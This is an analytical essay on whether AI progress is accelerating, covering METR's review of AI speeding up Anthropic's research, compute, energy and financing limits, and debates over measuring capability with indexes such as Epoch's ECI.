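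Research at Anthropic could speed up for reasons other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in pace. If the pace had doubled, that would mean it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure.

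One researcher interviewed said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more of them. So far AI mostly helps people in this way. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It sounds far too high for a company whose progress has only doubled, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures fit together. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

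1. Progress comes from both training compute and better software. If each used to supply half of it, and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for other proportions and for uncertainty about AI's share, and settles on two to three times.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in software grows with the square root of labour. Doubling it then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
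3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for the present speed-up of researchers is therefore about ten times.

This shows how 12 and 2 could both be right, but it does not confirm either. The answer depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If it grew with the cube root, tripling progress would take 27 times the labour, and the polls would look too low.

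METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that might stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the details.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and other key measures. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

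So the public has to decide how far to trust METR. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledged that criticizing their redactions could put that access at risk. But it has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In May it said that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

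METR's report is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, and fairly good evidence that AI is a large part of the reason. The factor of two is less certain, because the published data fit anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. Those data also cover tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving fastest. Broader measures of AI progress disagree about whether it has accelerated recently.

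### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

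But in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report can both be true. If research keeps getting harder, a laboratory needs more and more labour to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply much of that labour, and so be a major factor in the gains, while the trend stays straight. Chip makers similarly needed a growing research effort to sustain Moore's law. AI's contribution may also have risen after Google DeepMind collected its data.

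The gap between the two companies has several possible explanations too. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The two companies also use different internal indexes, and nobody has published a comparison of them. And the findings are closer than they first appear, because if Anthropic's true figure is 1.3 or 1.4, a slightly smaller effect at Google could easily be too small to stand out from the trend.

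The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how much each person contributes, since it counts someone who approves a change in ten seconds the same as someone who spends a day redesigning it. It does show that people at Google are still part of the loop, so Eth and Davidson's model of full automation does not yet apply there.

### Is there enough compute for experiments?

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who developed the 2025 model with Daniel Eth, called METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, since AI was already better at it, and improving faster, than he had realized. He saw only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating in a feedback loop. Full automation could make progress two or three times faster without starting such a loop.

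Progress will keep accelerating only if better AI supplies much more research labour, that labour produces much more research, and that research produces much better AI. METR's findings made Davidson considerably more confident that AI will supply the labour. They also made him slightly more confident that the research will improve AI enough, partly because reinforcement learning had made progress easier than he expected. He remained unsure whether extra labour would help much without extra compute.

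An AI researcher can think of an idea and write the code in minutes, but it usually has to train a model to find out whether the idea works. On the strictest view, once there is enough labour to use all the available compute, more labour achieves nothing. Davidson thinks Anthropic's experience rules this out, because the pace of progress roughly doubled with more labour while compute grew no faster than before. That seems right if METR's central estimates are right, but the argument is much weaker if the true speed-up was a factor of 1.2 and half of it came from hiring.

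A milder version of the bottleneck could still prevent runaway growth. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed chips produces only about 1.4 times as much research. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2, instead of above 1. Before allowing for fixed chips, Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4, which again leaves the question open.

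Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips each time the software doubles, the threshold returns to 1. Whether this happens depends largely on how much they can learn from small experiments. OpenAI's success in predicting properties of GPT-4 from far smaller models suggests that they can learn a lot. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers with time to spare could catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop failing runs early.

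But some methods may work only at large scale, so small experiments would never reveal them. Each past increase in compute let researchers try ideas at a new scale, and some of the progress they credited to cleverness may have depended on that. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would lose this source of new ideas. Davidson takes METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against this worry, though compute could still become a limit later. Overall, he thinks runaway growth "could go either way". Cotra is more alarmed, and argues that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

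Training time could also slow the loop. The largest models take months to train, so if each generation can design only a modestly better successor, faster research would still leave a long wait for each small improvement. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it larger. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay runaway growth but not prevent it.

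The model assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, but companies are still adding compute, which eases the limits on both experiments and training for as long as they can pay for and power it.

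## The case that progress will slow as its inputs run short

AI has improved steadily while developers have used several times more compute every year. They can't keep increasing compute that fast for long, and when they stop, progress may slow before anyone has built powerful AI.

### Logarithmic returns

Compute has logarithmic returns if each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Amodei described this "log-linear" pattern for reinforcement learning. If each extra 10 points on a test takes ten times the compute and the first 10 cost $1 million, reaching 40 costs $1 billion. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for compute, the scores form a straight line, which looks like steady progress.

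The philosopher Toby Ord warns against this impression in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, it published a chart of the model's scores on a mathematics contest for strong high school students. The scores rose in a straight line, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so steady gains took exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if its resource needs grow this way. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was clearly better than the last, but Ord remarks that one would hope for a visible improvement in anything given 70 times the resources.

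Ord is just as unimpressed by the scaling law for prediction error. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had already paid for one millionfold increase in compute to halve the error, and that by a third such increase it would probably be "game over". He thinks AI has improved impressively per year but poorly per dollar, though he accepts that a small technical gain could be worth a lot of money.

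Sam Altman accepts the logarithmic relationship but is far more optimistic about it. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. His other two observations were that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which leads people to use much more of it, and that the economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises linearly. He therefore saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially in the near future.

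Altman's argument works if each step multiplies the value of AI by more than it multiplies the cost. If a step costs ten times as much as the last, investors should keep going if it brings in twenty times as much, but they will eventually lose money if it brings in only five times as much. The argument depends most on his claim that value grows faster than exponentially, and he gives no evidence for it.

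Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer with a flat budget could get the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute roughly every two years. Progress would continue, but much more slowly than it has while budgets were also growing.

Altman's formula by itself implies that intelligence rises in steady steps rather than doubling. Steady steps are consistent with doublings if each step doubles something else, such as the length of task a model can finish.

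### What it took to sustain Moore's law

Moore's law also depended on a growing input. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the doubling of transistors took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip makers could afford them because the chip market was growing.

The history of Moore's law does show diminishing returns to research, as most accounts emphasize, but the returns were still very good. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 20 times, a million-fold increase, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore yielded about five doublings of the transistor count.

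AI developers are increasing their inputs far faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows 18-fold in less than two years. An industry can expand its research staff by 7 percent a year for half a century, but no developer can multiply its budget several times over every year for nearly that long.

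### Money, chips and electricity

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Together these give the fivefold annual growth in compute. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $43 billion after three years and $150 billion after four. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, and its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to 1.7 years.

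The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They could take still more, but Epoch AI notes that once their share is large, the growth of their compute will depend on total production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take "dramatic economic changes".

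Developers have also made training runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods and overtake one that started early. It expects developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

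Data centre construction schedules already suggest slower growth. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much in a little over a year. Sites this large take about two years to build, so any other site of that size due to open by then should already be under construction. Developers could still train one model across several sites.

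Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that then buys its chips.

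These figures show that money was still plentiful in November 2026, and the Bank expects the industry to need even more in 2027. But the Bank also warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A disappointing year could therefore reduce the investment that the next year's progress depends on, even without a technical setback.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double their present use (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the total includes 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and calls power grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck.

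The projected supply for all the world's data centres, a thousand terawatt-hours a year, is an average of 114 gigawatts. Suppose the largest training run now draws half a gigawatt, and chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt each year. If compute grew fivefold each year, the power needed would grow 3.3-fold each year. After four years, one training run would draw about 60 gigawatts, more than half the projected supply. Fivefold growth therefore seems unlikely to last through 2030 unless chips become efficient much faster, although Epoch AI writes that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

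### How much a slowdown in compute would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect progress, as measured by METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

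Their first equation relates the time horizon, *Y*, to training compute, *C*, and the efficiency of algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Doubling the efficiency has the same effect as doubling the compute. The researchers leave the function *F* open at first. Their second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if *E* keeps growing. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.

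So a slowdown in compute hurts twice, by making training runs smaller than they would have been and by leaving less compute for finding better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate. They also note that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates up to 2025. In their model, this can happen only if the time horizon is proportional to a fixed power, γ, of *A* × *C*. It follows that

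growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Their estimate of γ is about 0.45, and they take a figure of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. The two multiply out to roughly 0.89, which gives these doubling times:

| Growth in compute per year | Compute doubles every | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months | 7 months |
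| 2-fold | 12 months | 14 months |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 23 months |

Twofold growth a year is half the rate of fourfold growth, because it takes two years to produce the same increase. The first row is close to the actual growth between 2019 and 2025. The last row is about what better chips alone would provide if spending stopped growing.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that vary in size but share the same algorithms within each family. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. But the gains levelled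 off a little among the largest models. Two families are also a small sample, and the researchers did not consider the result decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The hardest milestones are delayed the most, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off among large models is real, even AI that can do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

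The model rules out runaway software progress by assumption, as the researchers say. Its second equation doesn't include labour, so in the model a million AI researchers would find better algorithms no faster than a hundred people with the same chips. When the team added human researchers, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, but this assumes that research staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the same figures imply that research labour growing nearly sevenfold a year would cancel out the whole slowdown. AI might supply labour at that pace, at least for a while.

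The forecast also relies on a fixed ratio between ability and compute, which no longer holds. METR's later measurements put the doubling time at under four months, while Epoch AI's figure for training compute is still fivefold a year. Ability has sped up without faster growth in compute. Either progress has become less dependent on compute for good, or the change is temporary.

### Why reinforcement learning may have been a bargain

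In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that developers got their early gains from reinforcement learning at little extra cost because they started with so little of it. According to OpenAI's charts, increasing this kind of training 10,000-fold raised scores on a mathematics contest from about 26 to 88 percent. The total cost of training hardly changed because reinforcement learning had been such a small part of it.

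Scaling up reinforcement learning stops being cheap as its cost approaches that of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table shows how much another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds to the total cost of training.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute after a further tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
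| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

If returns are logarithmic, each row gives roughly the same improvement, but the first raises the cost by 9 percent and the third by 450 percent. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025, and in October Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it.

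Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may work through a long problem and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Starting from Grok 4, that would use five years of the world's electricity.

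This estimate is uncertain. It relies on a few models, mostly one contest, and charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. It also assumes that developers do not find a better way to do reinforcement learning. The arithmetic in the table is much more reliable. It shows that a tenfold increase, whatever its benefit, costs far more once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total cost.

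Developers can also let a model think longer when it answers. Ord finds that 100 times as much thinking often raises a score from 20 to 80 percent, whereas reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute for the same gain. But the user or the company has to pay for the thinking on every task. Amodei's definition also requires millions of copies, and chips that could run a million copies of a model could run only about 33,000 if each did 30 times as much thinking.

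The slowdown has not yet shown up in Epoch AI's index of test results. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. Ord may have predicted the slowdown too early. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that. Those two increases could keep scores rising at the same rate for some time before progress slows.

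### Could better methods make up for it?

Better algorithms are the obvious way to sustain progress with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements make training about 3.5 times more efficient each year, close to the threefold figure Ord uses. Their margin of error runs from about 2 to 37 times, so the estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

Ord replies that such improvements make every step cheaper, but each step still costs the same multiple of the one before. He is right, but if costs fall threefold every year, developers can afford many more steps. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, makes the related point that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of calculation, and the practical burden depends on how efficiently developers can carry it out. Progress can therefore continue despite diminishing returns,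 as long as hardware, algorithms and whole systems keep getting more efficient.

How much progress would slow depends largely on whether algorithms would keep improving as fast if compute grew more slowly. Suppose spending levels off and training compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms also slow down, and progress falls to about a quarter of its former pace. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, progress would fall only to a little over half, which would disappoint investors but still be rapid.

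Entirely new methods could do more than that. In late 2024, larger models were bringing disappointing gains and newspapers were reporting delays to GPT-5. Then OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that outscored human experts on a test of PhD-level science questions. Reinforcement learning had become the main source of progress just as gains from pre-training slowed. Ord himself thinks there may be much more efficient methods to find, since people learn to think without reading the whole internet. But nobody can ensure that someone will discover such a method by the time the money runs out.

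Past predictions of a slowdown have a poor record, which is a reason to be wary of new ones. But many of those predictions were about what a method could learn, so a better method could refute them. Limits on budgets and power stations are harder to overcome this way, because a new method can get more out of each gigawatt but can't make 3.5-fold growth in spending last for decades.

Amodei's forecast could be right even if growth in compute later collapses, because he expects powerful AI within a year or two of mid-2026 and most of these limits should start to take effect between about 2027 and 2030. But if reaching powerful AI would take three or four years longer than he expects at the current pace, the remaining progress would have to come from slower growth in compute, and the delay could be much longer than three or four years.

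## The case that capability is not one quantity that can double

Forecasts of steady, accelerating and slowing progress all treat AI capability as a quantity with a rate of growth. Some critics reject that assumption. Intelligence, unlike a chip's transistor count, has no agreed unit, so the claim that it doubles every few months may have no definite meaning.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes this case in the most detail. He accepts that people can usually tell which of two models is better, but argues that they can't tell how much better. If he is right, AI has certainly improved, but nobody can say whether the improvement is exponential until someone supplies a unit and a reason for choosing it.

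### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runners who come first, second and third in a race may finish a second apart or an hour apart. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps represent equal differences in what is measured, but zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as length or a count of transistors, also has a true zero.

A statement about a scale is meaningful only if it stays true however one relabels the scale within its rules.

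| Scale | Permitted relabelling | What one can say |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | A is more than B |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | The gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | A is twice B |

Saying that something has doubled requires a ratio scale, but an interval scale is enough to say that each year's gain was twice the previous year's.

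An ordinal scale is enough to decide whether powerful AI has arrived, since Amodei's definition requires only that a system be better than the best people. Predicting the date from a trend takes more than an ordinal scale, because the forecaster has to know how far AI is from that level and how fast it is getting there.

Six correct answers on a benchmark are twice as many as three, but the score matters only as a sign of capability, which need not have doubled. Lewis points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50 percent better at maths than someone who scores 4. Adding ten easy questions that both get right would change the scores to 16 and 14, shrinking the advantage to 14 percent without changing either person's ability. Ratios are more meaningful for running times, because they almost directly measure the speed we care about. Someone who takes 20 seconds to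 run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its combined score for many benchmarks, with a formula from educational testing. Examiners use the same formula to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near its level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that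 best match all the recorded scores.

The formula uses only the difference between capability, *C*, and difficulty, *D*. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores would stay the same, so the data don't determine where zero is. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. An earlier version put GPT-5 at 2.7, according to Lewis. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

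| Version of the scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5 ÷ Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 130 | 150 | 161 | 1.15 |
| Subtract 100 | 30 | 50 | 61 | 1.67 |
| Subtract 110 | 20 | 40 | 51 | 2.00 |

All three rows fit the benchmark results equally well. GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top row and twice as capable in the bottom one. Subtracting a different number could produce any ratio above 1. The gaps of 20 and 11 points are the same in every row. Epoch AI tells readers that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves".

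An arbitrary zero is a problem only when someone uses the scale to calculate a ratio or a doubling time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar scale to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, and neither the zero nor the unit affects the resulting price index.

Epoch AI does say the gaps are meaningful, and that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis disputes this too, because the gaps depend on the shape of the curve in the formula. On this curve, going from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95 percent. If scores rose with capability in a straight line, the second improvement would take less than a third as much as the first. Both shapes fit the data about equally well. In a comparison that Lewis cites, the curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in scores, and a straight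 line with a floor and a ceiling explained 86.8 percent.

Lewis concedes that the choice of curve mostly affects the details. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models, since designers write new tests to distinguish between current models. He argues that the formula can separate a change in the models from a change in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

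An early version of the index showed a gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 perhaps twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Its developers suggested that frequent releases had made the later progress less noticeable, or that they had too little data on older models. Lewis thinks gaps on the index need not match anyone's sense of how much better a model is.

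The problem may not be permanent. Early thermometers had it too. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so the two kinds of thermometer gave different readings, and physicists needed a theory of heat to obtain a proper scale with an absolute zero. Lewis thinks something similar could happen for AI, and counts the regularity of scaling laws as a hopeful sign. But the thermometer scales differed only slightly, whereas AI progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another.

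### The same progress as a line and as an exponential

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If that ratio still holds, this is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The same progress could therefore be described as a gain of 14 points a year or as a doubling of capability every four months.

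Lewis finds the same relationship in METR's data. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen along roughly straight lines, and each increase of 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

One can turn any steadily rising score into an exponential. Suppose a child moves up one school year annually, and we define the child's "learning power" as 2 raised to the number of the school year. Learning power is then 2 in year one and 4 in year two, and it doubles every year after that. The new scale ranks children in the same order as before and adds no information about them. Likewise, saying that intelligence doubles is no more informative than saying that it rises, unless there is an independent reason to prefer the unit in which it doubles.

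Amodei has said that cognitive ability doubles every 4 to 12 months "depending on the metric". But on some metrics that rank the models in the same order, it doesn't double at all, which is a serious problem for his slogan of a Moore's law for intelligence.

### Skill and the ability to learn

Some critics think benchmarks measure the wrong thing, so a better unit would not satisfy them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet separates skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, after allowing for what was built into it, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

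Two students may get the same mark in a chess exam, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the one who needed ten hours is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Similarly, a model that plays better chess only because it was trained on more games has become more skilled but not more intelligent. A chart of benchmark scores doesn't distinguish skill from intelligence, because it omits what each model needed to reach its score.

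Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a system handles tasks it has not prepared for. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or by trying every possibility. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that when the third edition came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it and leading models scored below 1 percent. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent with the standard set-up.

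It is hard to know how much of that rise is intelligence in Chollet's sense. Models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach could define general intelligence too narrowly, in which case the test would measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

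Chollet's distinction is a stronger objection to the phrase "Moore's law for intelligence" than to Amodei's forecast. Powerful AI has to outdo Nobel laureates, but the definition doesn't limit how much data or electricity it may use to get there, so a very inefficient learner could qualify. Efficiency would still matter on the job, because a system that works alone for weeks on a new problem has to learn things it wasn't taught.

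### One ability or many?

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor in human intelligence, *g*. A single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the differences in people's scores. Others, including Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner, instead described several separate abilities.

Finding a general factor in test scores doesn't prove that a single ability causes it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews theories in which the factor emerges from many separate processes. In Godfrey Thomson's 1916 version, each test draws on a sample of these processes, and scores on different tests correlate because the samples overlap. The factor would then be a useful summary of the scores, like an average, but it would not cause them.

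The uneven abilities of AI models give the critics a further argument. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, completes half of the tasks that take people about 12 hours, yet Lewis mentions that it failed some of the short tasks in the same collection. A single level of ability describes such a system poorly, because if difficulty meant the same thing for models as for people, a model that can complete half of the 12-hour tasks should hardly ever fail one that takes a person a few minutes.

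Lewis draws the milder conclusion that models look uneven only from a human point of view, just as a bat scientist might say that people have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar. One axis may describe people fairly well and another may describe language models fairly well, with the two only loosely connected. This is still a problem for Amodei, because his definition compares models with people, and progress along the models' own axis need not carry them past people in every field at a predictable time.

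### The evidence for a common factor

The best reply to the critics is that scores on very different benchmarks do rise together. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other fields. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

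Several groups have found that one factor can summarize much of this pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gave each of 733 AI model versions a single capability score and reproduced their results on 40 measures fairly well. The median correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.88, and the lowest was 0.70.

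Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker general factor, which captured about half the variation in a broader set of benchmarks. A second, much smaller factor separated out models that were good at computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". This second factor was only borderline significant, but it fitted Anthropic's known focus on coding.

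The general ranking also stays much the same when different data are used. *Messier* (2026) built a capability scale from a separate collection of results and compared it with Epoch AI's for 74 models, finding a rank correlation of 0.84. Because the comparison used only ranks, it supports the order of the models but gives little evidence about the gaps between them.

These findings strongly suggest that "more capable" is a meaningful description, because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at coding and general knowledge too. But it is much less clear that a single underlying ability explains this pattern.

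### A shared ability or shared growth?

Newer AI models usually have more compute, more data and better training methods than older ones, so they would score higher on nearly every test even if the tests drew on unrelated abilities. Similarly, the numbers of bakers, dentists and house fires rise together across cities because bigger cities have more of everything. A statistician who analysed those numbers would find a strong common factor, which would be population. Compute could play the same role among AI models. Epoch AI warns that compute and release date affect its correlations in this way.

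Krakauer tried to remove part of this effect. He first found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. He then calculated how well a typical model of each release date would do, and checked whether models that beat this expectation on one benchmark also beat it on the others. They did, and one factor still explained 77 percent.

So the common factor does not come only from newer models being better. But Krakauer adjusted for release date, not compute, and models released in the same month can differ enormously in compute. Model size alone explains part of the factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one earlier study found that the number of parameters explained about 25 percent of the variation in models' general scores. In another, the largest of three factors had a correlation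 of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, which corresponds to about half the variation. Neither figure includes the amount of training data, so total compute may explain more. A cleaner test would be to train many models with equal compute on different mixtures of text and tasks. If the models that did best in chemistry also did best in law, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared ability.

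The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variation among Krakauer's models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence at most. A decline would make sense if developers had begun to specialize.

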